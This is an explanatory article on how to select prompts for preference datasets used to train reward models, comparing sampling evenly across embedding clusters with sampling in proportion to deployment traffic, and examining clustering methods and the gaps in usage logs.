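# Choosing prompts for preference datasets: evenly across embedding clusters or in proportion to deployment traffic

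## The two sampling rules and what they decide

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text. Developers then train them further to give more useful answers. Much of this training relies on comparisons in which an annotator (a paid person or another AI model) reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. A preference dataset is a set of prompts, each with two or more answers and a record of which answer the annotator preferred. Whoever builds the dataset must first choose the prompts. One rule is to sort prompts into groups of similar ones and draw equally from every group. Another is to draw each kind of prompt in proportion to how often users send it.

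Lambert gives a typical comparison in *Lecture 2* of a course on this kind of training. The prompt asks for a one-sentence explanation of why the sky is blue. The preferred answer names Rayleigh scattering and explains that air molecules scatter short, blue wavelengths more than long ones. The rejected answer attributes the colour to light interacting with "the atmosphere and stuff". The record shows only which answer was preferred; both could have been poor. In the formal definition in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, each prompt comes "from a prompt distribution". Each sampling rule is a proposal for what that distribution should be.

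### From comparisons to a reward model

A reward model is a model trained on a preference dataset to score an answer to a prompt. Developers usually build one by adding a final layer to a language model, so that it outputs a single number r(x, y) for answer y to prompt x. A plain comparison contains no such number, so something has to connect scores with choices. The usual link is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that the chance of preferring answer A to answer B is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

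P(A preferred to B | x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means 73%, and a lead of 3 means 95%. Lambert describes the model as "a useful approximation, not a law of nature", and the textbook's description is similar.

Training looks for the scores that make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible. For one comparison, with c for the chosen answer and r for the rejected one, the loss is

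−log σ(r(x, y_c) − r(x, y_r))

The loss is 0.69 when the two answers tie, 0.13 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and 2.13 when it trails by 2. Its gradient with respect to the score difference is larger the more wrong the model was about the comparison. The gradient's size is 0.5 at a tie, 0.12 when the chosen answer leads by 2 and about 0.02 when it leads by 4, so a comparison that the model already predicts with confidence barely changes the model.

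Only differences between scores for answers to the same prompt matter here. *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) points out that adding any function of the prompt to the reward gives an equivalent reward model, because the addition cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. So a score of 3 for a poem and 1 for a piece of tax advice doesn't show that the poem is better. A comparison between poems also carries no direct information about tax advice. Anything learned from one kind of prompt transfers to another through the parameters that the network uses for both.

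The training loss is an average over the whole dataset, and this is where the choice of prompts gets in. Suppose the prompts fall into K groups, and a share α_k of the comparisons comes from group k. Then the quantity that training minimises is

L = α_1 L_1 + α_2 L_2 + … + α_K L_K

where L_k is the average loss within group k. A group that supplies 1% of the comparisons makes up 1% of the objective, unless the developer does something to change that.

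Once the reward model exists, developers use it to train the language model itself. In the simplest version the language model writes perhaps ten to thirty answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and the developer trains the language model on the best ones. The fuller version is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the book behind the lectures, writes its objective as the average reward minus a penalty for drifting from the starting model:

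maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's distribution of answers has moved from the old one, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that movement. Subject to this penalty, the language model shifts towards answers the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. If the reward model overrates confident answers to legal questions, the language model will tend to become more confident about law. This stage also uses prompts, which can differ from those used to train the reward model. For InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, OpenAI used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

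Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). The choice of prompts still matters. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that DPO replaces the explicit reward model with an implicit reward difference, so it has the same problem of which comparisons count and whose.

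### Clusters, shares and the budget

To draw evenly from groups of similar prompts, a developer needs a way to measure similarity. The standard tool is an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, so prompts with similar meanings get similar lists. *Improving Task Diversity in Label Efficient Supervised Finetuning of LLMs* (2025), for instance, takes the numbers from the next-to-last layer of a language model as it processes the prompt. Each list can be treated as a point in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. A cluster, which survey statisticians would call a stratum, is a group of prompts whose points lie close together.

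Clusters of real prompts vary widely in size. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) sorts prompts from LMArena, a public site where visitors vote between two models' answers, into 400 clusters under broader headings. Programming and software development account for about 30% of the prompts.

The fraction of deployed use that falls in cluster k is its traffic share, γ_k. The fraction of the preference dataset that comes from it is its sampling share, α_k. In this notation the rules are short:

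- Cluster-uniform sampling sets α_k = 1/K for every cluster.
- Traffic-proportional sampling sets α_k = γ_k.

Survey statisticians call these two rules equal and proportional allocation. *Sample allocation for efficient model-based small area estimation*, published by Statistics Canada, also describes a combined allocation between the two.

A developer has to choose between the two rules because comparisons cost money, and on a fixed budget every comparison given to one cluster leaves one fewer for the others. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a report on curating preference data at large scale, puts the price of one annotated pair at $0.10 to $0.70, for between ten seconds and five minutes of work. Lambert puts a smaller contract with a data vendor at about $500,000. Careful labelling raises the cost per usable comparison. Wang and colleagues, for example, had at least three people rate every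 answer, excluded roughly half of all the annotations and finished with 10,681 prompts.

Take a developer with four clusters and a budget of 10,000 comparisons, one per prompt.

| Cluster | Traffic share γ | Traffic-proportional sampling | Cluster-uniform sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 7,000 | 2,500 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 2,500 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 400 | 2,500 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 100 | 2,500 |

Cluster 2 gets the same number of comparisons under both rules because its traffic share is a quarter. Switching from the traffic rule to the uniform one takes 4,500 comparisons from cluster 1, adds 2,100 to cluster 3, and adds 2,400 to cluster 4, whose total increases 25-fold. The uniform rule also requires much more searching, because the developer has to go through about 250,000 logged prompts to find 2,500 from a cluster that receives 1% of traffic. Cluster 4's traffic share would be 0.01 whether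 it held questions about drug doses or requests for limericks.

### The case for each rule

The argument for following traffic is that errors matter more in clusters that get more use. If the reward model picks the wrong answer at rate e_k in cluster k, the error rate across all use is the sum of γ_k e_k, so an improvement of one percentage point in cluster 1 lowers it as much as an improvement of 70 points in cluster 4. By that measure, devoting a quarter of a dataset's budget to 1% of use looks wasteful. Lambert gives similar advice for instruction tuning, the earlier stage in which a model learns from example answers, saying that the best prompts match the tasks the model will face. *Chapter 3 Stratification*, part of an online text on survey sampling, also warns that equal allocation performs poorly for national estimates.

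However, additional comparisons on common prompts soon add little information. Suppose the only thing to learn in each cluster were how often annotators prefer the longer of two answers, and the true figure were near one half. A hundred comparisons would estimate it with a standard error of 5 percentage points, 2,500 with 1 point, and 7,000 with 0.6. The last 4,500 comparisons in cluster 1 would therefore reduce the standard error by 0.4 of a point. Moving most of them to cluster 4 would reduce the standard error there by 4 points. According to the same sampling text, equal allocation ensures a minimum level of precision in every stratum.

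Some experiments support the idea that many comparisons teach little, though none tests it cluster by cluster. *Skywork-Reward-V2* reports that adding 12 million uncurated pairs to a small seed set brought almost no gain. Poor labels could explain this as well as repetition could, since curated pairs did keep helping. In *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization* (2025), DPO training on a tenth of the prompts, selected for high preference variance, beat training on the full dataset. Preference variance is high when a reward model's predicted preferences differ widely between pairs of answers to the same prompt. Such prompts can occur in crowded or sparse clusters. Both results make it less likely that sheer volume is what matters, but neither specifically favours giving clusters equal shares.

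The toy calculation doesn't show that the uniform rule is better overall, either. Weighted by traffic, switching to it loses 0.28 of a point in cluster 1 and gains 0.10 in clusters 3 and 4 together. Even with returns that diminish this fast, the uniform rule takes too many prompts from cluster 1 to serve the average user best. It is much the better choice if the developer cares about the worst-served cluster.

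### Sampling, weighting and the target

The argument about users concerns the target distribution, the mix of prompts on which the reward model is meant to do well, while the argument about common prompts concerns which data to buy. A developer can accept both by keeping deployment traffic as the target, sampling more evenly than traffic, and then weighting the examples to adjust for the difference.

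An importance weight is the factor by which an example's loss is multiplied so that the weighted sample represents the target distribution. For a cluster, it equals the target share divided by the sampling share. If the developer in the running example samples uniformly but wants the loss to reflect traffic, the weights for clusters 1 to 4 are 2.8, 1, 0.16 and 0.04. Training then minimises the traffic-weighted loss, while the dataset still contains 2,500 comparisons from cluster 4. Weighting reduces precision, and how much it changes the fitted model depends on the model. But it lets the developer choose the sampling shares separately from the shares in the loss.

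Developers already weight comparisons for other reasons. For InstructGPT, annotators ranked several answers to each prompt, and a ranking of K answers yields K(K−1)/2 pairs, or six pairs for four answers. OpenAI divided each prompt's loss by its number of pairs, so prompts with more pairs didn't count more.

The target is the easiest of the three decisions to make without noticing. RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, has 2,985 tasks in four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety and Reasoning), and its overall score is the plain average of the four category scores. A developer who picks a reward model by that score has adopted a target that gives each category a quarter of the weight, regardless of what users send. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* makes the broader point that a score fitted to pooled comparisons depends on the sampling scheme, the assumed model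 of how people choose and the loss function, so it isn't a neutral measure of "human preference".

To isolate the effect of the prompt mix, the running example assumes the same annotators and the same way of producing answers and choosing which to compare under both rules. The choice of answers matters a good deal, because a model learns little from a prompt if the rejected answer is always obviously bad. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) presents methods for finding the most informative pair of answers when the labelling budget is small. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, lists who should do the comparing among the field's open questions, along with whether disagreement between annotators is noise or signal.

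Real datasets seldom follow either rule exactly. Wang and colleagues drew evenly from about 1,000 topics but also favoured complex prompts. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes an open language model, capped one large collection of real user chats at 35% of its mix. For InstructGPT, OpenAI started with prompts from its traffic, then removed near-duplicates and kept roughly 200 per customer organisation (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022). Many developers publish less about how they select prompts. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of AI companies' prompt selection, reported that Anthropic's crowdworkers made up their own prompts in 2022 and found no further information in the company's later work.

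## How prompts are grouped into clusters

Under cluster-uniform sampling, the number of comparisons a topic gets depends on where the boundaries between clusters fall. In the four-cluster example, cluster 1 holds 70% of traffic and gets 2,500 of the 10,000 comparisons. Suppose it contains programming prompts, and a second run of the clustering software splits it into Python and other programming. Each of the five clusters now gets 2,000 comparisons, so programming gets 4,000. Its share rises from 25% to 40% and each of the other three clusters loses 500 comparisons, even though traffic hasn't changed. Traffic-proportional sampling gives programming 7,000 comparisons in both cases, because a developer can draw prompts at random from the logs without using clusters.

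When prompts are sampled evenly across K clusters, a subject that occupies m of them gets m/K of the sample. The clustering settings therefore determine each subject's share, even if the person who chose them only wanted tidy groups.

### From text to groups

The developer first embeds each prompt. The choice of embedding model and input text determines which prompts count as similar. Shao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Balanced Data Sampling for Language Model Training with Clustering*, joined each instruction to its answer and embedded the first 1,024 tokens (word fragments). *Knoll* (2025) used GPT-4o to state the task in each user's query, then embedded that statement instead of the query. This groups requests for the same task even when users word them very differently.

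Many developers then reduce the number of dimensions in the embeddings. As *BERTopic* (2022) explains, the more dimensions there are, the closer the distance from a point to its nearest neighbour gets to the distance to its farthest, so distance becomes a poor measure of similarity. The usual tool is UMAP, which looks for a lower-dimensional layout that keeps neighbouring points together, though some similarities are lost. *Chatbot Arena* (2024), a paper on the site now known as LMArena, used it to go from 1,536 dimensions to 5. *IssueBench* (2025), which collects realistic prompts to test models for political bias, went from 768 to 20.

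Next comes the grouping itself, for which there are two common methods. In k-means the developer fixes the number of clusters, K. The algorithm places K centres, assigns every prompt to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its prompts, and repeats until little changes. It is trying to minimise the total squared distance between prompts and their centres:

Σ_i ‖x_i − c(i)‖², where x_i is prompt i's embedding and c(i) is its centre

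BERTopic, Grootendorst's widely used software, relies on a density method, HDBSCAN, which looks for crowded regions with sparse ones between them. It replaces the ordinary distance between two points a and b with

max{core(a), core(b), d(a, b)}

where core(a) is the distance from a to its k-th nearest neighbour. A stray prompt has a large core distance, so it can't act as a bridge between two crowds. HDBSCAN then links the points into a tree and keeps the groups that persist over a wide range of density thresholds. The developer sets a minimum cluster size, and the number of clusters follows from the data. Prompts outside every dense region get no cluster.

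Neither method is clearly better. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) reports that k-means on embeddings from a large language model beat BERTopic on most measures in all seven of its datasets. In *Investigating Thematic Patterns and User Preferences in LLM Interactions Using BERTopic*, Bhandarkar, Mishra and colleagues (2025) preferred HDBSCAN for chatbot conversations because k-means forced some of them into clusters where they didn't fit.

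Similar data can produce very different numbers of clusters. The *Chatbot Arena* pipeline used a minimum cluster size of 32 and found 600 clusters of user prompts. Bhandarkar and colleagues worked on conversations collected partly through the same site, set the minimum much higher, and tuned the settings until they had 29 topics. If 10,000 comparisons were divided evenly, each cluster would get about 17 with 600 clusters and about 345 with 29. At least eight of the 29 topics concern software, including Linux storage, Swift programming and HTML forms, while one covers health advice. Sampling evenly across the 29 topics would give those eight software topics 28% of the dataset and health advice 3.4%.

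Methods of searching for good settings don't answer this question. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' reliance on companion chatbots, describes a grid of 32 runs, scored to reward distinct, well-separated topics and penalise a high outlier rate, one dominant topic, or fewer than 8 or more than 80 topics. Those criteria are sensible for finding readable themes, but they don't measure whether the prompts in a cluster call for much the same judgement. A preference dataset needs clusters that meet that condition, so that the reward model can learn something about the other prompts in a cluster from a comparison on one of them.

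A developer also has to decide what to do with outliers, and there may be many. In *IssueBench*, HDBSCAN placed 61.2% of the prompts in 396 clusters and left about 12,500 without one. Discarding the outliers gives 39% of the prompts no comparisons. Treating them as a 397th cluster gives them 25 of 10,000 comparisons under the even rule, against roughly 3,900 under the traffic rule. Assigning each outlier to its nearest cluster keeps them all but makes the clusters looser. Researchers who want clean topics can reasonably drop outliers, as Bhandarkar and colleagues did with about 24,000 prompts, but it is strange to do so before applying the even rule, which is meant to protect unusual prompts.

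### Why k-means favours crowded regions

K-means normally produces splits like the one in the programming example. *Automatic Data Curation for Self-Supervised Learning* (Vo, Khalidov and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a small example in which k-means looks for three clusters among 5,000 points spread evenly between 0.9 and 1.1, two points at 2 and two at 3. The natural centres are 1, 2 and 3, with a total squared distance of 16.7. But centres at 0.95, 1.05 and 2.5 reduce the total to about 5.2 (the paper has 6.0). Merging the rare groups adds little to the total because they have so few points, while splitting the big one reduces it a lot. An equal draw from the resulting clusters takes two-thirds of the sample from the big group and one-third from the two rare groups combined. When Vo and colleagues ran k-means on a large pool of web images, 300 of the 10,000 clusters represented "website".

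There is a formula for the effect. If p is the density of the data in d dimensions and the number of centres is large, the density of k-means centres is proportional to

p^(d/(d+2))

Since every cluster supplies the same number of examples, the sample follows this density too. Drawing equally from k-means clusters therefore behaves like a power allocation, in which sampling share is proportional to traffic share raised to a power between 0 (uniform) and 1 (proportional). In one dimension the power is 1/3, so a region 100 times as dense as another gets 4.6 times as many centres. In five dimensions it gets 27 times as many, and in 384 dimensions, a common size for small embedding models, 98 times. A developer who draws evenly from thousands of k-means clusters could therefore unintentionally sample almost in proportion to traffic. The real effect is probably weaker, since the formula is a limit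 for very many centres and embeddings tend to vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates.

One partial fix is to merge clusters whose centres nearly coincide. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) notes that k-means on image embeddings leaves such redundant clusters behind. Vo and colleagues propose something more thorough, hierarchical k-means:

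1. Run k-means on all the embeddings and keep the centres.
2. Run k-means on those centres, counting each as one point however many examples lie behind it.
3. From each new cluster, keep only the few points nearest its centre. Run k-means on this thinned set, then reassign all the points at this level to the new centres. Repeat, typically ten times.
4. Treat the latest centres as the data for the next level, and continue for three or four levels.

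Each round starts from points that are more evenly spread than the last, because a crowded region is represented by its centres instead of all its points. After T rounds the power falls to (d/(d+2))^T, which approaches zero, the uniform case, but does so slowly when d is large. In 384 dimensions, about thirty rounds would only bring it to about 0.85, so the method must work in practice because embeddings have a much lower effective dimension, or because of something the formula leaves out.

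The sampling then runs from the top of the tree down. At each branching, the algorithm chooses the quota n that brings Σ min(n, s_j) as close as possible to the target, where s_j is the size of branch j. For a target of 1,000 and branches of 5,000, 600, 100 and 50 examples, n is 425. The algorithm takes 425 examples from each of the two large branches and every example from the two small ones, with no repeats. The same calculation then divides each quota among the smaller branches below.

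Vo and colleagues tested this on 743 million web images. They selected about 100 million, trained an image model on them without labels, and measured how accurately a simple classifier could classify images using what the model had learned. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet-A, a set of pictures that earlier classifiers got wrong, and on iNaturalist 2018, which has many rare species.

| Training images | ImageNet-A | iNaturalist 2018 |
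|---|---|---|
| Whole pool, no balancing | 46.9% | 65.9% |
| Plain k-means | 58.0% | 70.1% |
| Four levels | 66.4% | 75.7% |
| Four levels, no resampling (step 3) | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Four levels, random starting centres | 47.7% | 69.0% |
| Four levels, embeddings trained on the uncurated pool | 39.6% | 63.0% |

Even plain k-means helped considerably. In the last two rows, however, poorly chosen starting centres removed nearly all the gain on ImageNet-A, and balancing with poor embeddings did worse on both tests than no balancing. The number of clusters made much less difference. Doubling it at the top level raised one of these two scores by about a point and lowered the other by about the same amount. The paper gives no rule for choosing the number of clusters.

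Vo and colleagues also trained language models of 7 billion parameters on web documents, and balancing the data raised scores on all six benchmarks, for instance from 35.5% to 40.1% on the science questions of ARC-Challenge. But the balanced image model was slightly worse at outlining objects and judging depth in bedrooms, buildings and other indoor scenes, which made up at least 5% of the image pool and 0.6% of the balanced set. The uniform rule has a similar but larger effect on a chatbot's most popular uses. *DINOv3* (2025), which presents a later image model from Meta, describes training data that mixes the two aims, with one part from hierarchical k-means and another from a retrieval system.

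These gains were found in models that learn general features from unlabelled data. A reward model starts from a language model that already has such features and trains on far fewer examples, so the size of the gains is weak evidence of what to expect for preference datasets. The geometry of k-means, however, is the same for prompts.

### What topic clusters leave out

Clusters, even perfectly spaced ones, can balance a dataset only on the differences that the embedding captures, and ordinary text embeddings mostly capture topic. *Organize the Web* (2025) compared k-means clusters of web pages with separate labels for topic and format (such as news article or tutorial). It used normalised mutual information (NMI), which is 0 when two groupings are unrelated and 1 when they coincide. The clusters scored about 0.46 against topic and 0.13 against format. Going from 24 clusters to 576 changed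 these figures by at most 0.03, so finer clusters did little to separate pages by format.

Clustering methods often exclude difficulty by design. *Who Defines "Best"?* told the model that summarised each LMArena prompt to "Ignore sentiment, style, or difficulty". If 95% of the prompts in a coding cluster are easy questions about syntax, a random sample from it will also be about 95% easy questions, whatever share of the dataset the cluster gets.

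Stakes are even harder to capture with embeddings. "How much ibuprofen can I take?" and "How much ibuprofen can I give a three-month-old?" will probably have similar embeddings, but a wrong answer to the second is far more dangerous. Prompts on the same topic can also require different kinds of judgement. For example, an annotator may be reliable at counting syllables to check whether a sonnet scans but lack the taste to judge whether it is moving, or the reverse.

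Non-English prompts can end up missing or underrepresented in two ways. Bhandarkar and colleagues removed non-English text before clustering, which would leave none for any later sampling rule to select. Multilingual embedding models are designed to place translations close together, so a Swahili question about taxes falls in the same cluster as English ones, and a random draw from that cluster returns mostly English prompts.

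A developer can label these other properties separately and draw evenly from the combinations, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Four hundred topics, three levels of difficulty and two levels of stakes make 2,400 combinations, or about four comparisons for each in a dataset of 10,000. The developer can therefore add only one or two properties, and has to choose which.

### Grouping by effect on the model

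Another approach groups examples by how they would change the model. *Clustering-Based Balanced Sampling and Allocation with Data Parallelism for High-Performance Fine-Tuning* (Kim, Nam and colleagues, 2026) points out that texts on different subjects can push a model's parameters in the same direction, while similar-looking texts can push them in different ones. Calculating this direction, the gradient, for every parameter takes a lot of computation, so the paper's method, CluSTER, uses a substitute that takes less. For each token of the correct answer, it multiplies the model's last internal representation, h, by p − 1, where p is the probability the model gave that token. Tokens the model already predicts well therefore contribute almost nothing. CluSTER averages the results over each answer, scales each average to a standard length and clusters the scaled averages with k-means.

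Kim and colleagues designed this for instruction tuning, but the idea carries over to reward models. If the reward is a weighted sum of the features h that the network computes for a prompt and answer, with Δ the chosen answer's lead in reward, the gradient of the Bradley–Terry loss with respect to the weights is

−(1 − σ(Δ)) (h_chosen − h_rejected)

The direction of the gradient depends on how the two answers differ. A cooking question and a history question could be in the same gradient cluster if the annotator preferred the shorter answer in both. Two medical questions could be in different clusters if the annotator preferred the more cautious answer to one and the more direct answer to the other. For a reward model, gradient similarity is arguably a better measure of redundancy than shared topic.

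The formula requires the label. Before an annotator has chosen, the developer knows the line along which a comparison will move the weights but not which way along it, and even knowing the line requires having both answers. Gradient clusters are therefore better suited to thinning an existing dataset than to deciding which prompts to buy comparisons for. They also don't determine the number of clusters, K. Kim and colleagues set K to the number of processors training the model in parallel, which is convenient for dividing up the work but would be an arbitrary basis for deciding how much to sample from each cluster.

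### Junk clusters and unstable ones

Spam, pasted fragments and broken text often form small, tight clusters, because copies of the same junk resemble one another and little else. If 40 of 400 clusters are junk and together receive 1% of traffic, sampling evenly across clusters would give them 1,000 of the 10,000 comparisons, while sampling in proportion to traffic would give them 100. According to *Coresets for k-Means* (2026), a theoretical paper on sampling for clustering, practitioners routinely treat a very small fraction of points as outliers rather than as an extra cluster. Small clusters can also have too few prompts for an equal split. In *IssueBench*, an equal split calls for 25 prompts from each cluster, but the smallest has 15. Shao and colleagues, who were sampling training text, warn that uniform sampling repeats small clusters so often that the model overfits to them.

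*From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024) describes a pipeline that clusters user prompts with BERTopic. Some clusters consist mostly of trivial prompts such as "hi", so a language model scores each prompt on seven qualities, including specificity, domain expertise and creativity. The pipeline keeps only clusters with a high average score and samples evenly from them. This filter suits a benchmark of hard questions, but in a preference dataset it might discard short, badly spelled messages from people in distress. A developer would want to read the low-scoring clusters before dropping them.

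Clusters can also change from one run to the next. Researchers usually measure this with the adjusted Rand index, which is 1 when two groupings agree completely and about 0 when they agree no more than they would by chance. *TriTopic* (2026) reports a score of about 0.72 between runs for standard topic-modelling software. *Beyond the Rabbit Hole* (2026), which analysed 12,747 online posts with 50 topics, found 0.87 for BERTopic, 0.53 for a method in which a language model assigned the topics, and 0.14 for LDA, an older method based on word counts. *Holistic Evaluations of Topic Models* (2025) attributes the variation in BERTopic to UMAP and HDBSCAN.

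The index may also overstate a grouping's repeatability for this purpose. It counts pairs of items, and most pairs that share a cluster come from the big clusters, so the score can stay high even when the membership of the small clusters changes. The uniform rule raises the shares of those small clusters most. A grouping can also be repeatable but wrong. *Repeatability is not recovery* (2025) tested LDA on artificial texts with known topics and found that its runs agreed with one another more than with those topics.

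Evidence on changing the embedding model is mixed. Grootendorst found that BERTopic's topics were about equally coherent with most of the embedding models tried, but coherence doesn't measure whether the same texts are grouped together. Bhandarkar and colleagues got much poorer separation when they switched models. In *RAILS* (2026), switching changed the average NMI with the correct labels by at most about one point. But RAILS uses embeddings only to propose candidate labels, and a language model assigns the final one. Changing that language model changed the score by several points.

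A developer can check how sensitive the clusters are to the random seed, embedding model and cluster count by repeating the clustering with several of each. *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025) used five additional seeds to identify topics that did not reappear. For a preference dataset, it is more useful to compare the share of the uniform sample that goes to each broad subject. If medicine gets 2% of the comparisons in one run and 6% in another, the developer should set its share by hand.

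## What deployment traffic counts and leaves out

Traffic-proportional sampling doesn't require drawing cluster boundaries, but its result depends on whose use the logs record and on what counts as one unit of use. Survey statisticians call the list from which they draw a sample a sampling frame. A telephone directory can serve as a frame for a town's adults, but it omits everyone without a listed number. Such gaps cause coverage error, and calling more people from the same directory doesn't reduce it.

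### Who is missing from the log

The gaps in OpenAI's monthly figures on ChatGPT use are typical of what a log can omit. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers messages from accounts that individuals manage. It excludes enterprise accounts and Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other work, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business and technical use. *Download data and methodology*, which describes an earlier release, lists more exclusions: users who opted out of model training, users who say they are under 18, deleted conversations, and accounts that were closed or banned. Prompts sampled from data like this will include few from teenagers and probably too few from people trying to misuse the model, although the deployed model has to respond to both groups.

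The effect on a cluster's share follows from simple algebra. If a fraction W of all use lies outside the frame, then

share in the frame − true share = W × (share in the frame − share outside it)

Rijo (2026), in *Writing drops from 34% to 21% of ChatGPT requests since July 2024*, reports from the OpenAI data that help with programming, maths and data analysis made up 4.6% of requests in September 2026. If the data omit a fifth of all use and half of that fifth is technical (both numbers are invented), the true technical share is 13.7%, about three times the reported share. The coverage error in this example is 9 percentage points, far larger than the sampling error. OpenAI classifies a million requests a month, which gives a standard error of about 0.02 of a percentage point.

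### Messages, people or tokens

Even a complete log gives different traffic shares depending on what the developer counts. For example, a week's log might cover 100 users, five of them programmers. The programmers each send 200 messages in 10 conversations, while the other 95 users each send 5 messages in 2 conversations about other topics. Answers average 1,000 tokens for the programmers and 200 for everyone else. Four of the programmers and eight of the others pay for a subscription.

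| Unit counted | Programming | Everything else | Programming share | Comparisons out of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users | 5 | 95 | 5% | 500 |
| Conversations | 50 | 190 | 21% | 2,083 |
| Paying users | 4 | 8 | 33% | 3,333 |
| Messages | 1,000 | 475 | 68% | 6,780 |
| Output tokens | 1,000,000 | 95,000 | 91% | 9,132 |

A developer could describe any of these five allocations as proportional to traffic.

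Real products show a similar gap between share of users and share of output tokens. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz et al., 2026) compared the use of Codex and ChatGPT in June 2026. Fewer than 1% of people with individual accounts had used Codex in the previous 28 days, yet Codex produced 16.5% of this group's output tokens across the two products. Among users in organisations, 17.3% had used Codex, and it produced 63.3% of their output tokens.

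Agents also make it less clear what counts as one message. In its June *Economic Index* report on Claude use, Anthropic (2026) looked at sessions that produced a blog post or article. The median session took 13 rounds of back-and-forth in Anthropic's chat products but only one human prompt in Claude Code, its coding agent. Counting human messages would therefore give the chat version about thirteen times the weight. Counting calls to the model would instead give the agent too much weight, because Claude Code splits a coding job into many smaller calls, each with its own task label (Anthropic, 2026, March report).

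The choice between counting messages and counting conversations has a smaller effect. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sampled conversations and took one message from each, so a long conversation counted no more than a short one. OpenAI's later figures come from sampling messages directly. The first method put non-work use at 53% in mid-2024, and the second puts it at 48.4% for July 2024, though other changes in method may explain part of the difference.

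For a reward model, the message is the most natural unit to count, because the model scores one answer at a time. But counting messages lets a few heavy users determine most of the target. One compromise is to cap the number of messages counted per user, much as OpenAI did for InstructGPT with a limit of roughly 200 prompts per organisation. In the example above, a cap of 20 messages per user reduces programming from 68% to 17%. Token counts are useful for forecasting computing costs, but they're a poor measure of how much an answer matters, since an important answer, such as one about a drug dose, may be only one line long.

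### What people use assistants for

OpenAI's figures come from a language model that gives each request one of 23 labels, grouped under seven topics. Rijo examined the latest release and found large changes over two years.

| Share of ChatGPT requests | July 2024 | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Writing | 34.1% | 21.4% |
| Practical guidance | 26.1% | 28.1% |
| Programming, maths and data analysis | 13.5% | 4.6% |
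| Images and other media | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| Work-related, across all topics | 51.6% | 32.2% |

Claude's traffic looks quite different. Anthropic studies it with Clio, a system that uses a language model to summarise conversations and then groups the summaries, so analysts see groups instead of individual chats. For the March report, Anthropic sampled a week of use in February 2026 and matched conversations to a US government list of occupational tasks. Tasks from computer and mathematical occupations accounted for 35% of conversations on Claude.ai, the chat product. The two companies define their categories differently, but that probably doesn't explain a gap as wide as the one between 35% and 4.6%. A developer that used another company's traffic shares could be badly wrong about its own users.

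Traffic also differs between one company's products. According to The Decoder, Anthropic analysed 1.2 million sessions from May 2026 of Cowork, its agent for office tasks. About half were business operations and text work, and few involved software, because programmers tend to use Claude Code. Agent use is growing fast. Johnston and colleagues report that weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold in the first five months of 2026, and Anthropic says that Claude Code users now spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool. A developer who trains one reward model for chat and agents has to decide how much each product should count before sampling prompts, and the Codex figures show that the answer depends heavily on the unit used to measure traffic.

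### Public chat logs

Researchers without access to a company's logs often use public collections of conversations instead. The best known are WildChat, LMSYS-Chat-1M and ShareGPT, and users came to be included differently in each.

- WildChat contains conversations with a free third-party chatbot whose users agreed to share them for research.
- LMSYS-Chat-1M, as Bhandarkar and colleagues describe it, came from about 210,000 internet addresses between April and August 2023. The people behind them were using Chatbot Arena or a demonstration of Vicuna, an early open model.
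- ShareGPT contains ChatGPT conversations that users chose to publish with a browser extension, so it favours exchanges that someone thought worth showing to others.

None of the three is a random sample of people who use an assistant. Visitors to Chatbot Arena, for instance, often come to test models, and people who do so tend to ask different things from people with everyday questions. Programming and software account for about 30% of prompts from LMArena, a later name for the same site. The corresponding ChatGPT share was 13.5% in July 2024 and 4.6% in September 2026, even though OpenAI's category also includes maths and data analysis. Arena prompts could therefore overstate programming by a factor of two to six for a general chatbot like ChatGPT, but they would be about right for Claude.ai.

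Bhandarkar and colleagues analysed topics in data that include answers from gpt-4-1106-preview, which came out in November 2023, after the collection period they give. Their topics may therefore describe a later dataset from the same site.

Public logs also affect the companies' own figures. OpenAI's researchers don't read ChatGPT messages, so they checked their classifier against human labels on WildChat conversations. If ChatGPT users write differently from WildChat users, the classifier's error rate on ChatGPT traffic could differ from the one they measured. Developers who train on WildChat can limit its influence by capping how much of it they use, as the Olmo 3 team did.

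### Why present traffic may be the wrong target

A reward model shapes answers that users will read months after the developer samples the prompts, and traffic changes in the meantime. A developer who divided 10,000 comparisons by ChatGPT's shares in July 2024 would have given 1,350 to technical help and 200 to images and other media. Using the September 2026 shares, the developer would give them 460 and 880. But a category's share can fall while its use grows. Chatterji and colleagues found that work-related messages kept growing, but other messages grew faster.

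Some changes in traffic follow the calendar. Anthropic's June report shows personal use of its chat products rising from around 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. On April 14, the day before the US filing deadline, tax questions were eight times as common as on an average day in May. Coursework fell from 19% of Claude.ai conversations in November 2025 to 12% the following February, partly because some students were on holiday. A sample from a single week can therefore be far from the yearly average. A full year of logs averages out these swings, but lasting changes in use take longer to show up in it.

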